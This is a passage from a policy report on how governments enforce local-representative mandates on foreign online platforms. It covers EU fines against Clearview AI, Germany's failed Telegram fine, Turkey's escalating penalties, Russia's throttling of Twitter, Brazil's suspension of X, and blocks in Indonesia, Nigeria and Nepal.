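A Californian judge could in theory still enforce the fine out of comity, a general respect for other countries' legal acts. Kastlová knows of no case in which an American court has done this for a foreign penalty. She also rejects a suggestion in an earlier report commissioned by the EDPB, *Study on the enforcement of GDPR obligations* (2023), that the "act of state" doctrine might help. Under that doctrine, American courts do not question what a foreign government does on its own territory, but this does not help the government collect money in California.

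England is, if anything, less promising. Kastlová quotes the rule in the leading textbook, *Dicey, Morris & Collins*, that English courts will not enforce "a penal, revenue or other public law of a foreign state", directly or indirectly. American courts have not extended their own rule to public law in general, which leaves a small opening for foreign regulators. In 2001 an Arizona court enforced an order for nearly $500,000 in investigation costs that a Canadian securities regulator had won against a man it found had committed fraud. The court did so because the regulator was recovering money it was owed, not imposing a penalty. A Dutch regulator could try to recover its own costs in America the same way, but an English court might well reject such a claim as an attempt to enforce foreign public law. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which has applied between the EU and the UK since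 July 2025, does not change this, because it excludes administrative matters and privacy.

The regulator would have trouble finding a procedure to enforce a penalty notice in China. Chinese courts can recognise foreign civil judgments under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, but a Dutch penalty notice is neither civil nor a judgment. The regulator might also lack the evidence to issue one, because China's Personal Information Protection Law forbids companies from giving personal data stored in the country to foreign law enforcement agencies without the government's approval.

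When a company has no assets in the EU and is unlikely to pay a fine voluntarily, Kastlová advises regulators to consider referring the case to the FTC or suggesting that the people affected sue for compensation, which American courts are much more willing to enforce than fines. Neither route works for a failure to appoint a representative, because that breaks no American law and it would be hard to show that anybody lost money as a result. New treaties could solve the problem, but there is little sign of them. According to Captain Compliance's *Unlocking Global Data Protection*, an EDPB report of February 2026 found that cooperation with authorities outside Europe still relies mostly on informal arrangements.

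### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, is better known than Locatefamily and is accused of something worse. It copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool that uses them to identify people. It has no office in the EU, and Privacy Company's *Extraterritorial enforcement of the GDPR in light of Clearview AI's recent fine* describes it as uncooperative with European regulators. Clearview maintains that the GDPR does not apply because it offers no services in the EU.

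Four EU regulators have fined Clearview a total of €90.5 million. PPC Land, a trade news site, gives the dates and amounts, and Bell gives the share of the Italian fine that was for having no representative. The EDPB's summary of the Dutch decision, *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, lists the lack of a representative after five other violations and gives no separate amount for it.

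| Country | Announced | Fine | Part for the missing representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | €600,000 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Cited as a breach, no separate amount known |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | None, as the decision rests on other breaches |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Cited as a breach, no separate amount known |

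Failing to appoint a representative therefore accounted for 3% of the only fine with a known breakdown. That amount is close to Locatefamily's €525,000 fine. Both are far below the legal maximum for this breach, which is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The regulators' main complaint was that Clearview collected people's faces without a legal basis, and appointing a representative would not have required it to delete any photographs.

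France also threatened Clearview with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply after a two-month deadline, and in 2023 it imposed €5.2 million in such penalties. That brings the EU total to €95.7 million. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* reports that noyb, an Austrian privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, claims Clearview has paid none of its fines. Clearview did not immediately respond to Reuters. By October 2025, Clearview said it had collected more than 60 billion images.

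Regulators and campaigners have since turned their attention to the people who run Clearview. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's managers personally liable. Directors can be liable if they know about a violation, have the power to stop it and choose not to. On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, under a section of the country's data protection law that makes some violations a crime. Schrems argued that prosecutors who run cross-border cases over stolen bicycles should also act when someone takes the personal data of billions of people.

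Criminal charges against managers do not depend on an American court enforcing a fine. A manager charged in Austria risks arrest when travelling to Europe. But prosecutors first have to take the case, and a manager who stays in the United States is about as hard to reach as the company's money there.

Wolfsen also warned that Dutch organisations that use Clearview could expect heavy fines. Regulators can carry out this threat because these customers are in their jurisdiction. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using the tool. Such fines can stop European police from using Clearview, but they do little to stop the company from adding European faces to its database and selling it elsewhere.

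In Britain, Clearview and the regulator are still disputing whether the law applies to the company. The UK regulator fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in May 2022. Clearview appealed, arguing that only foreign law enforcement agencies use its service, and a tribunal agreed in 2023. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 and sent the case back to the lower tribunal. It held that UK data protection law covers Clearview because its clients use the service to monitor people's behaviour. The law firm HSF Kramer considers the ruling a possible warning to foreign companies that thought they were out of reach, but notes that enforcement against such companies has been rare.

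By December 2026 there was still no public sign that Clearview had paid a European fine, that Austrian prosecutors had brought charges, or that the Dutch inquiry into the company's managers had produced a result.

### Germany fines the wrong Telegram

Germany's case against the messaging app Telegram shows how much trouble a regulator can have before it even tries to collect a fine. The Network Enforcement Act required large social networks to give users a way to report illegal content and to name somebody in Germany who could receive legal documents. That person has a narrower job than a GDPR representative, but both give authorities someone to deliver documents to. The Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the act, concluded that Telegram had met neither requirement.

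From April 2021 the office tried to deliver letters inviting Telegram to respond to Dubai, where it believed the company had its headquarters. The Independent reported that these attempts failed even with help from the Emirati authorities. The office then published a notice in the Federal Gazette, which can count as delivery under German law when ordinary methods fail. *The messenger service popular on phones is to pay over €5 million* reports that a law firm then responded for Telegram but did not persuade the office to drop the case.

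In October 2022 the office fined Telegram FZ-LLC €4.25 million for lacking a proper reporting channel and €875,000 for not naming a recipient, according to the office's press release, quoted in OMKB's *5 Millionen Dollar Strafe gegen Telegram*. Telegram objected. The office upheld the fines in April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the case went to the Bonn District Court.

The court has since overturned both fines because the office had fined the wrong company. heise online's *Wrong recipient* reports that, in the judge's view, the deciding factor is who actually controls the service. App stores listed Telegram FZ-LLC as the provider, but Telegram Messenger Inc. almost certainly ran the infrastructure and managed the users. The judge remarked that the office should have checked Telegram's privacy policy. When heise reported the ruling, the office could still appeal to a higher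 court in Cologne.

The office's mistake was avoidable, but it was also guessing at something that a named recipient could have told it. The Dutch regulator had the same difficulty with Locatefamily. Bell points out that a company that names nobody is easy to catch, but such a company can also be hard to identify and serve with legal papers, and the regulator must do both for a fine to be upheld.

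### Do fines work only on companies with something to lose?

None of these three companies is known to have paid an EU or German fine, and none had assets that the regulator fining it could easily seize. A regulator that cannot use a foreign court has to collect from assets in its own jurisdiction, so its ability to collect depends almost by definition on the company having assets there. Fines might still influence companies without local assets in other ways.

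The large technology companies with European headquarters in Dublin have not paid most of their fines either. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) puts the fines that Ireland has imposed since 2018 at €4.04 billion, the highest total in Europe. Li and Zhang's *Does the EU GDPR really bite?* notes that the largest fines remain uncollected while the companies fight them in court. An unpaid fine is therefore weak evidence that a company is beyond reach. Once the appeals end, Irish authorities can take money from a subsidiary in Dublin, but nobody in Europe can do that to Clearview.

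Clearview's own record is better evidence because it shows how the same company responded in two jurisdictions. In March 2025 it reached a settlement in an American class action over the same copying of people's photographs. Unlike European regulators, American courts could have enforced a judgment against it. The cases also differ in that the American claimants wanted compensation and relied on different laws, but the contrast is what one would expect if Clearview responds to courts that can reach its assets.

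It is much less certain whether fines change what absent companies do. Locatefamily removed data at the regulator's request even though it had little to fear. Clearview has spent years contesting its British fine, although it could apparently have ignored it as it ignored the others. Telegram, which named no recipient in Germany, has since given the European Commission an address under the Digital Services Act. None of these cases shows that a fine changed what a company did, but they suggest that absent companies care about more than the assets a regulator could seize. They may worry about their reputation, future customers in Europe, or whether their executives can travel there.

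The famous cases are also a skewed sample. Regulators usually fine a foreign company after it has ignored their letters, so companies that gave in when they received a letter never appear in a list of fines. Counting only Locatefamily, Clearview and Telegram therefore probably understates how well enforcement works.

The fines could also have frightened other companies into appointing a representative, even if the companies that were fined ignored them. Repeating DataRep's survey could test this. If the appointment rate among companies with no European office had risen well above 7.6% since 2021, and had risen most where regulators were most active, then fines would be influencing companies that have no assets to seize. If the rate had barely moved, that would support the view that companies without assets in Europe can safely ignore Article 27.

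Even a large rise in appointments would need careful interpretation. A lawyer quoted in the IAPP commentary said that "the bad guys do not appoint Article 27 representatives." A business that wants European customers to trust it may appoint one after reading about the Locatefamily fine, but it was probably not mistreating their data to begin with.

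## Advertising bans, throttling and blocking

A government that cannot collect a fine from a foreign company can still pressure local intermediaries, as Goldsmith and Wu described. Advertisers can cut off a service's income, and network operators and app stores can cut off its users. Turkey, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Nepal have all used or threatened such measures in disputes with foreign platforms. Turkey got nearly every large platform to appoint a representative, apparently without throttling any of them for not having one. Nepal blocked 26 platforms, and its prime minister resigned within a week.

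### What each measure does

An advertising ban forbids local businesses from buying advertisements on a platform. Users keep their access, but the company loses sales and local advertisers lose a way to reach customers. Turkey's ban applies to Turkish taxpayers, so a German hotel chain could presumably still advertise to people in Istanbul. A ban would also have no effect on a service that earns its money from subscriptions.

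Throttling slows a service's traffic without cutting it off. Text may still load while pictures and video stall. This harms users first, then the company as many of them leave. Because slow connections have many ordinary causes, users may blame the company or their phone network, which makes throttling less risky for a government than openly blocking the service.

Blocking makes the service unavailable, and network operators have several ways of doing it:

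- They can tamper with the lookup system that turns a website's name into a numerical address. Users can get around this by switching to a foreign lookup service.
- They can discard all traffic to the service's numerical addresses. This works until the service moves to new addresses, or to addresses it shares with thousands of other websites.
- They can inspect traffic for the service's name, which takes special equipment.

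App stores can also remove the service's app. That stops new downloads, but installed copies keep working unless the operators block them too.

### How researchers measured the slowdown of Twitter in Russia

Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, began slowing Twitter on 10 March 2021 because the company had not removed posts the regulator considered illegal. It said the slowdown covered all mobile services and half of landline services. Iran had slowed its internet connections before an election in June 2013 (*Censorship Chokepoints*, 2025), but Russia targeted a single company. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021), who began measuring the slowdown within hours, call it the first large-scale use of targeted throttling for censorship in *Throttling Twitter*.

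The researchers first had to show that somebody was slowing Twitter on purpose. One of them set up a website that fetched one image from Twitter and another from elsewhere, then compared the speeds. Between 11 March and 19 May, the website recorded Twitter as much slower in 34,016 measurements from 401 Russian networks.

The team then ran a more controlled test from eight internet connections inside Russia, seven of which had slow access to Twitter. They recorded the download of a 383-kilobyte image from Twitter on the eighth, then replayed the recording between each of the seven slow connections and a server at their university. The replay did not involve Twitter's servers, but the speed still fell to between 130 and 150 kilobits per second, so those servers could not be the cause. The image takes about 22 seconds to arrive at that speed. When the researchers inverted every bit of the recording,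 so that nothing in it was recognisable, the slowdown disappeared.

Altering one part of the recording at a time showed that the website's name triggered the throttling. A browser usually sends this name in readable form in its first message when it opens an encrypted connection. Inspection devices on the Russian networks looked for Twitter's names in that message and, once they found one, discarded any data above the speed limit in either direction. The devices were within the first five steps of the data's route from the user and behaved almost identically at different internet providers.

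Russian providers had previously run their own blocking equipment, using a list from the regulator, Roskomnadzor. The regulator controlled the new devices directly, so it could slow a service uniformly across the country without relying on thousands of providers to carry out its orders.

At first, the filter also slowed Microsoft and Reddit. It looked for the address of Twitter's link-shortening service, and their addresses contain the same string of letters. Roskomnadzor took more than a day to correct this. Techdirt's *Russia Ramps Up Censorship Beef With Twitter Using Deep Packet Inspection Tech* (2021) quotes the network analyst Doug Madory, who saw traffic to the state telecoms company Rostelecom drop by as much as 24% on the first day and attributed the drop to the throttling.

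In April Roskomnadzor threatened to block Twitter completely if it did not comply by 15 May. Twitter removed 91% of the posts in question. On 17 May, after 68 days, the regulator lifted the slowdown on landlines but kept it on mobile networks. Xue and colleagues conclude that Twitter's compliance proves the technique works. This conclusion is a little too strong, because in the same weeks Twitter also faced fines of 8.9 million roubles and the threat of a total block.

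The case still matters for judging representative mandates because Russia got Twitter to remove most of the posts before it had any law requiring the company to open an office. Russia passed that requirement, known as the landing law, in July 2021.

Russia slowed Twitter again on 26 February 2022, two days after invading Ukraine, and was blocking it by 4 March, according to OONI's *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022). By then the government probably wanted to keep Russians off Twitter altogether, which would have left the company little to gain by complying.

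### How far VPNs weaken a block

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a server in another country. The local network operator can see the connection to the VPN but not to the blocked service, so neither blocking nor throttling takes effect. Xue and colleagues confirmed that VPNs got around the Russian throttling. They also found several technical workarounds, such as splitting the browser's opening message into pieces that the inspection devices could not reassemble, but expected only "power users" to adopt those.

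*Censorship Chokepoints* cites research by Khan and colleagues, who found that some VPN software blocked or redirected traffic in line with local censorship in Turkey, Russia, South Korea, the Netherlands and Thailand.

Governments can fine people who use VPNs to reach a blocked service. When Brazil's Supreme Court suspended X in August 2024, Justice Alexandre de Moraes set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $8,900, for anyone who used a VPN or similar means to reach it. He also ordered Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but suspended that part of the order the same day to spare other companies needless trouble. Another judge, Luiz Fux, supported the suspension of X but objected to applying the decision indiscriminately to people who weren't part of the case, according to Brasil de Fato.

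A VPN is less useful when the blocked service is a social network, because people use a social network to reach other people. If nine in ten Brazilians stop posting, the rest can still get in with a VPN but have much less reason to. CNN (2024) reports that many users moved to the rival networks Bluesky and Threads during the suspension. Someone who plays a game alone or uses a search engine loses much less when other people leave, so more people should get around a block on those services.

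### Turkey's ladder

Turkey amended its internet law in July 2020 to require a local representative from every foreign social network with more than one million daily users in the country. The duty took effect in October. Companies that ignored it faced a fixed series of penalties, which Esin Attorney Partnership and CMS's *Turkey adopts strict new regulations for foreign social media platforms* set out:

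1. Thirty days after a formal notice, a fine of 10 million lira (€1.15 million at the time).
2. Thirty days later, a further fine of 30 million lira (€3.45 million).
3. After another thirty days, an advertising ban.
4. Three months into the ban, a 50% cut in the platform's bandwidth, if a judge agreed.
5. Thirty days later, a cut of up to 90%, again with a judge's approval.

The law also gave companies a reason to comply. According to Gün + Partners' *Amendments to the Law No 5651 Concerning Social Media*, a platform that appointed a representative would pay only a quarter of its fines, and the advertising ban and any rulings reducing its bandwidth would lapse. A platform with both fines would owe 10 million lira (about $1.3 million) instead of 40 million (about $5.3 million).

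The authorities imposed the first fines in November 2020 and the second in December. On 19 January 2021 they banned advertising on Twitter, its video service Periscope, and Pinterest. The table shows how far the penalties had escalated when each platform agreed to comply.

| Platform | When it agreed to appoint | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | By early November 2020 | No fine |
| YouTube | 16 December 2020 | Days after the second fines |
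| TikTok, Dailymotion | Before mid-January 2021 | Between the second fines and the advertising bans |
| LinkedIn | By 18 January 2021 | Before the advertising bans |
| Facebook | 18 January 2021 | The day before the advertising bans |
| Twitter | 19–20 March 2021 | Two months into its advertising ban |
| Pinterest | After 19 March 2021 | Advertising ban |

Periscope was losing users and was already due to close that March. When Twitter agreed to appoint a representative, the first bandwidth cut was weeks away. BusinessLIVE's *Turkey bans ads on Twitter under new social media law* (2021) quotes the deputy transport minister, Ömer Fatih Sayan, as saying that the 50% cut would come in April and the 90% cut in May. Sayan later said he was pleased that Twitter would comply without the cuts, according to TRT World's *Twitter to establish legal entity in Turkey* (2021). No court seems to have imposed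 either cut on any platform for lacking a representative.

The timing is strong evidence that the threats worked. Only VKontakte, a Russian network, complied before any fines were imposed, and several of the others complied shortly before the next penalty was due. The fines were tiny for a company like Facebook, which had revenue of about $86 billion in 2020, but they showed that the authorities were keeping to their timetable. The threat of a bandwidth cut was also believable, because Turkey had blocked Wikipedia for almost three years until January 2020.

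The advertising ban probably mattered more than its legal force would suggest. Gün + Partners' *Sanctions lined up for social network platforms in Turkey* notes that the ban bound advertisers, not platforms, and that the law set no specific penalty for advertisers who ignored it. Turkish businesses became hesitant anyway, and some questioned whether their advertising contracts were still valid.

Twitter's promise to appoint a representative was not enough to end Turkey's advertising ban. Turkey lifted the ban on 28 December 2021, nine months after the promise. By then the company had appointed its representative and met its reporting duties, according to Yeni Şafak's *Turkey lifts ad ban on Twitter* (2021).

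Twitter's compliance did not last either. In July 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company, Turkey again banned new advertising on it for having no representative. Sayan warned that Turkey could cut its bandwidth by up to 90% if it did not name one within three months, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye bans ads on Twitter over failure to appoint local official*. A state may have to enforce its mandate again after a company changes owners.

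Digital rights groups opposed the law from the start. EFF, an American group, called the fines draconian and warned that throttling could make websites practically inaccessible in Turkey. EFF feared censorship, and Turkish officials did want a representative who would answer removal orders within 48 hours. Whether platforms appointed a representative is a separate question from how they responded to those orders.

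### X in Brazil

Brazil's 2024 dispute with X began with orders to block accounts. X had a subsidiary in São Paulo and a representative at the time, although the dispute is often described as a fight over a missing representative.

In his written vote on the suspension, Moraes (2024) says that on 7 August he ordered X to block the accounts of nine people, including a senator and a teenager, within two hours or pay 50,000 reais a day. Police were investigating efforts to expose and intimidate federal officers working on cases before the court. Google and Meta also received blocking orders and, by his account, obeyed them on time.

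X did not obey. A court official then tried and failed to deliver notice of the fine to X's representative, though receiving legal papers is a representative's simplest function. The official learned that the representative no longer had the job, and could not get a telephone number for the lawyer who had replaced him, Rachel de Oliveira Villa Nova Conceição.

On 16 August Moraes gave X another 24 hours to comply. If it did not, Conceição would face a fine of 20,000 reais a day, removal from the subsidiary's management, and arrest. The next day X kept its service online but announced that it was closing its Brazilian operations to protect its staff, who it said had no control over what the platform blocked.

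Brazil's threats against X's representative therefore left it without one. Similar threats in Russia had made Google and Apple remove an app within hours, but those companies wanted to keep their staff and business in Moscow, while Musk was prepared to close X's Brazilian office. X's subsidiary had earlier told the court that only the foreign companies running the platform could decide whether to obey its orders. Moraes took this as evidence that Musk made the decisions.

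The judge then froze X's Brazilian accounts on 18 August, according to OAB/RS, the bar association of the state of Rio Grande do Sul. The accounts held too little to cover the fines. On 24 August he ruled that X and Starlink, the satellite internet provider owned by Musk's company SpaceX, formed a "de facto economic group" and were jointly liable. By 29 August, Starlink's accounts were frozen too.

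Collecting X's fines from Starlink was the most aggressive step in the case and the hardest to defend. Starlink had not disobeyed the orders to block accounts on X. Musk held about half the shares in SpaceX, Starlink's parent company, by Moraes's figures, so other investors were sharing the cost of a dispute about a different company. Moraes relied on Brazilian case law that lets courts disregard the legal separation between companies when their owner uses them to evade obligations. The step worked as a way of collecting the fines because Starlink had customers, money and a satellite licence in Brazil.

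On 28 August he gave X 24 hours to name a new representative, and the court served the demand partly through a post on X. Nobody replied in time, so on 30 August he ordered the platform suspended until it obeyed the outstanding orders, paid the fines and named a representative. X became unavailable to its 20 million Brazilian users that weekend, Fortune (2024) reports, and a panel of the court upheld the suspension on 2 September. Starlink at first told the telecoms regulator, Anatel, that it would not block X while its money was frozen, but it gave in within days.

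JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024) reports that on 11 September Moraes ordered the transfer of 18.35 million reais from the frozen accounts to the treasury and then unfroze the accounts. X still did not comply with his orders.

A week later X became available again in Brazil. It had begun routing its traffic through Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, so operators could not block the new addresses without cutting off other businesses. On 18 September Moraes ordered X to stop using Cloudflare and similar services to get around the block, or pay 5 million reais a day, according to *Top court justice orders X to end new blockade circumvention* (Almeida, 2024). X said the return had been unintentional.

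Within days X had reappointed Conceição as its representative and started to block the accounts. Moraes kept the suspension in place because X had not yet met all the conditions, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk's X takes first step to comply with judge* (2024). On 27 September he also fined X 10 million reais for getting around the block and Conceição personally 300,000 reais, as MercoPress' *De Moraes imposes new fines on X before lifting the ban* (2024) reports.

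These fines and the earlier 18.35 million come to about 28.6 million reais, or $5.2 million, which matches the total X reported paying. X caused one last delay by sending the money to the wrong bank account, Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) reports. Moraes restored the service on 8 October, after a little over five weeks. The condition was that X obey the court's decisions about removing accounts, according to Diario de Los Andes' *El Supremo de Brasil desbloquea la red social X*.

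In late September, X reappointed its representative in Brazil and obeyed the content orders, but these are separate results. X had the same representative in early August and ignored the orders anyway. Reappointing her only restored the situation from before X closed its office, and it was not enough to bring the service back. X's real concession was blocking accounts it had publicly refused to block.

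The suspension is the most likely cause of that concession. Losing 18 million reais had not been enough, and X gave way within days of the court closing off its route around the block. It was also losing users to its rivals. But the evidence can't separate the effect of the suspension from that of the threatened fine of 5 million reais a day, since X faced both at once. Brazil's chief prosecutor, Paulo Gonet, cited a press report that Musk had complied with hundreds of removal orders from India and Turkey without complaint. If that is right, X's refusal was specific to Brazil rather than a fixed principle, which may be why pressure could change it.

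Rumble, a smaller American video platform, responded very differently to the same judge. In February 2025 he gave it 48 hours to name a representative and ordered it to remove the account of a fugitive blogger living in Florida. Rumble did neither, and he suspended it on 21 February, according to International IDEA's *Video-platform Rumble is banned in Brazil* (2025). A year later Rumble was still banned, though it had briefly evaded the block by routing its service through another company's network. The Star's *Brazil seeks to restore block of Rumble video app* (2026) reports that Anatel expected to have the block working again within days. By then the dispute had spread to American tariffs on Brazilian goods and sanctions on senior judges.

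Rumble probably had much less to lose than X. It is popular with conservative users in the United States, and defying a Brazilian judge may even have improved its standing with them.

### Indonesia, Nigeria and Nepal

Indonesia's demand was lighter than a representative mandate. Its communications ministry required foreign online services to register by 20 July 2022, which they could do from abroad without opening an office. But the registration rules also required services to remove prohibited content within 24 hours, or four hours in urgent cases, and to give officials access to data. Google, Meta and most other large companies registered around the deadline.

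On 30 July the ministry blocked eight services that had not registered, including the games store Steam, the payments company PayPal and Yahoo's search engine. Steam and Yahoo registered and were available again on 2 August. PayPal registered in the same week.

The blocking hurt the ministry mainly by angering the public. Gamers could not reach games they had bought, and freelancers who took payment from foreign clients through PayPal could not reach their money. The ministry reopened PayPal after about a day, before the company had conceded anything, initially for five working days so that people could withdraw their balances. Indonesia has since blocked an AI chatbot as well.

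Nigeria's block lasted much longer. On 2 June 2021 Twitter deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari threatened separatists by referring to the country's civil war. Two days later the government announced it was suspending Twitter. Mobile operators blocked the service on 5 June, and the attorney general threatened to prosecute people who kept using it. Many Nigerians turned to VPNs.

The government restored access on 13 January 2022, after 222 days. It said that Twitter had agreed to register a company in Nigeria, appoint a country representative, pay local taxes and give officials a direct channel for reporting posts. Twitter did not restore the president's post. The agreed concessions were substantial, but most were promises, and the government gave up its means of pressure by restoring access before Twitter had carried them out.

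NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, estimated that the block cost Nigeria's economy about $250,000 an hour, or roughly $1.3 billion over 222 days. The estimate is probably too high, since it comes from a general formula and many businesses kept using Twitter through VPNs or moved to other platforms. The block also hurt Nigeria's reputation. In July 2022 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled that the block had been unlawful and violated freedom of expression.

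Nepal had the worst outcome of the three. In late August 2025 the government gave social media companies seven days to register, name a local contact and appoint people in the country to handle complaints and compliance. On 4 September it ordered operators to block 26 platforms that had not registered, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube and X. People used these platforms to run small businesses and to talk to relatives working abroad.

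Young people were already angry about corruption and the wealth that politicians' children displayed online. On 8 September large crowds protested in Kathmandu, and police opened fire. At least 19 people died that day. The government lifted the block that night, after about four days, although the companies had not registered. Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned on 9 September as protesters set fire to parliament, and the death toll eventually passed 70.

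The block triggered the protests but was not their only cause, so it would be wrong to blame the registration rule for every death. The block still failed badly. Nepal had more success when it blocked TikTok alone in November 2023, and it lifted that block in August 2024 after the company agreed to cooperate with the authorities. TikTok had since registered, so it stayed online in September 2025, and protesters used it to organise.

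### Why some threats worked

A rough calculation explains many of these results. A platform that earns $60 million a year in a country would lose $5 million for each month it was blocked. If a representative costs $1 million a year, the platform should appoint one as soon as it expects a block to last more than about six days. If obeying the orders that come with the representative would cost it $100 million in lost users and reputation elsewhere, it should accept a block of more than a year and a half. Rumble's position was probably closer to the second case. Steam only had to register, so it had little reason to refuse.

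This also suggests why states can get companies to appoint a representative more easily than to obey orders. A company gives up little by appointing one and can still hope to resist particular orders later. Brazil had to get X to do both, and complying with the content orders was the bigger concession.

A state's leverage depends partly on the size of its market, which revenue measures better than population. Nigeria has more people than Turkey or Brazil, yet it had to block Twitter for 222 days before the company made promises. Twitter probably earned little there, although no public figure for its Nigerian revenue seems to exist.

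A government also has to be able to sustain a block for longer than the company can withstand it. This is easier when users have alternatives. Brazilians could move to Threads, and Nigerians still had Facebook and WhatsApp. Nepal blocked nearly all the alternatives at once, so its users all had the same grievance on the same day. Indonesia had a milder version of this problem when it blocked PayPal, because users could not move their money to a competitor during the block.

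Turkey avoided most of this by moving slowly. It gave companies months to comply, told them exactly which penalties would come next, and started with ones that users would not feel. Almost every platform complied before the penalties would have affected users. Nepal, by contrast, went straight from a seven-day deadline to a total block. Turkey's approach depends on companies believing that the state will impose the final penalties, and a state that has never blocked anything may have to do so once before they take the threat seriously.

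These cases are few, and they differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. Like the European fines, they also leave out companies that gave in quietly and governments that considered a block but decided against it.

The pattern fits the view that companies comply mainly because they could lose the market. Russia got Twitter to remove posts without having a local representative to deal with, while Brazil had one and still could not get its orders obeyed until it took the platform offline. A representative mandate may still make the threat of losing the market easier to use. A missing representative is easy to prove, so the government has a simple reason to start applying pressure, and the company can end it by appointing one, provided the government does not attach other conditions, as Brazil did.

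## What changes after a representative is appointed

Turkey got most large platforms to appoint a representative, but a company can do that without changing anything else. Regulators rarely report how well representatives work, so it is harder to tell whether companies behave differently afterwards. Some evidence comes from removal figures in Turkey, a change to South Korea's data protection law, and Telegram's dealings with the Belgian regulator.

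### Removal requests in Turkey

Twitter used to refuse most of the Turkish government's requests to remove posts and accounts. In the first half of 2017 it granted 11% of them at least in part, according to Statista's *Turkish Authorities Top For Twitter Censorship*. Duvar English's *Turkey ranks second in terms of Twitter takedown requests against journalists* puts the rate for 2014 to 2020 at about 34.5%. Twitter agreed to appoint a representative in March 2021. In the first half of 2024 the company, now called X, complied with 68% of Turkish requests, The Washington Times (2024) reports, and X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* gives 85.66% for the following six months.

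| Period | Turkish requests | Granted in Turkey | Granted worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 49,500 | 34.5% | Roughly 30% |
| First half of 2024 | Just over 9,000 | 68% | 71% |
| Second half of 2024 | 11,107 | 85.66% | 81.89% |

Removals increased even more. Twitter granted about 17,000 Turkish requests in the seven years before it agreed to appoint a representative, and X granted 9,514 in the last six months of 2024.

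Most of the change in Turkey may have nothing to do with having a representative there, because the company's removal rate rose by about as much worldwide. Quartz reports that the company used to grant roughly 30% of removal requests worldwide. That rate has since risen by about 52 percentage points, compared with 51 in Turkey.

Twitter's worldwide compliance rate for removal requests was already rising when the company gave in to Turkey. It reached 54% in the first half of 2021, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey ranks 3rd globally in requests for content removal from Twitter*. The article calls this an 88% increase, which implies a rate of about 29% in the previous period. Turkey sent only 5,454 of the 43,387 requests, according to Bianet's *Turkey third country with most content removal requests from Twitter*. Even if Twitter had gone from refusing every Turkish request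 to granting every one, that would explain only about half of the worldwide increase.

The worldwide rate is an imperfect comparison, however, because Japan sent 71% of all requests in the second half of 2024. X granted 83.64% of Japan's requests and 90.42% of the EU's, but only 62.86% of those from countries it does not list separately. Turkey's rate is much higher than that last figure. X's local representative could be one reason, but so could the size of Turkey's market or its record of blocking websites.

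Several other things also changed between 2020 and 2024:

- Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The company then stopped publishing its regular transparency reports until September 2024, so there are no comparable figures for the period from his takeover to the end of 2023.
- Turkey increased the penalties for ignoring removal orders in 2022.
- Before the 2023 presidential election, Turkey threatened to throttle X and Meta. Both companies admitted that they had blocked content in response, according to an open letter by Human Rights Watch (2025) and two other groups.

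X may not have had a valid representative during that election. Two months later, Turkey banned advertising on the platform because it lacked one. If X had none in May, the threat of throttling worked without a representative.

Other platforms' figures also suggest that having a representative does not determine how often a company complies. Human Rights Watch reports 2024 compliance rates of 91.8% for TikTok, 79.15% for Instagram, 77.5% for Google's products as a whole and 42% for Facebook, although all of these companies had appointed representatives. Instagram's and Facebook's rates differ even though Meta owns both, but Kieran Maynard's *Türkiye — Law No. 5651 transparency reports* notes that Meta combines some of their counts, which makes this difference less reliable.

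Tumblr, a small blogging platform, probably has too few Turkish users for the mandate to apply. In the second half of 2016, it complied with 16% of government removal requests, most of which came from Turkey, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (2018). Automattic's *Government takedown demands* shows that Tumblr complied with 76% of Turkish requests in the second half of 2024. That increase is larger than Twitter's, but Turkey made only 17 requests in the later period. It made two in the next six months, and Tumblr granted one of them.

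The mandate could still have had some effect on Twitter. A better test would compare Twitter's compliance rate in Turkey in the six months before March 2021 with the rate in the six months after, and then compare that change with the change in countries that had no such law. The figures above show only that Twitter became much more compliant in Turkey at about the same time as it did elsewhere.

### South Korea rejects the law firms

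South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act requires large foreign companies to name a representative, whose duties include handling privacy complaints, reporting data leaks, and giving documents to the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. Many companies named a law firm or a separate company, even when they had a Korean subsidiary. Korean critics regarded some of the separate companies as shells.

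Appointing an outside law firm as the representative was legal, but it defeated much of the requirement's purpose. The firm could receive the commission's letters, but it did not run the service or keep its records. Korea's parliament therefore amended the law in 2025. A foreign company that has set up a Korean subsidiary must now name that subsidiary as its representative.

The commission checked which representatives companies had named before the amendment took effect on 2 October 2025. AliExpress, Temu, Airbnb, the Chinese carmaker BYD and Oracle had already named their own subsidiaries, according to 이 (2026) in the ZDNet Korea report *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*. Another 16 companies had a subsidiary but had named someone else. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the robot vacuum maker Roborock and the clothing retailer Shein.

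Past enforcement may partly explain which companies complied early. The commission had fined AliExpress in 2024 and Temu in May 2025, and one of Temu's breaches was having no representative. Size and legal resources do not explain early compliance, since Google and Microsoft had plenty of both.

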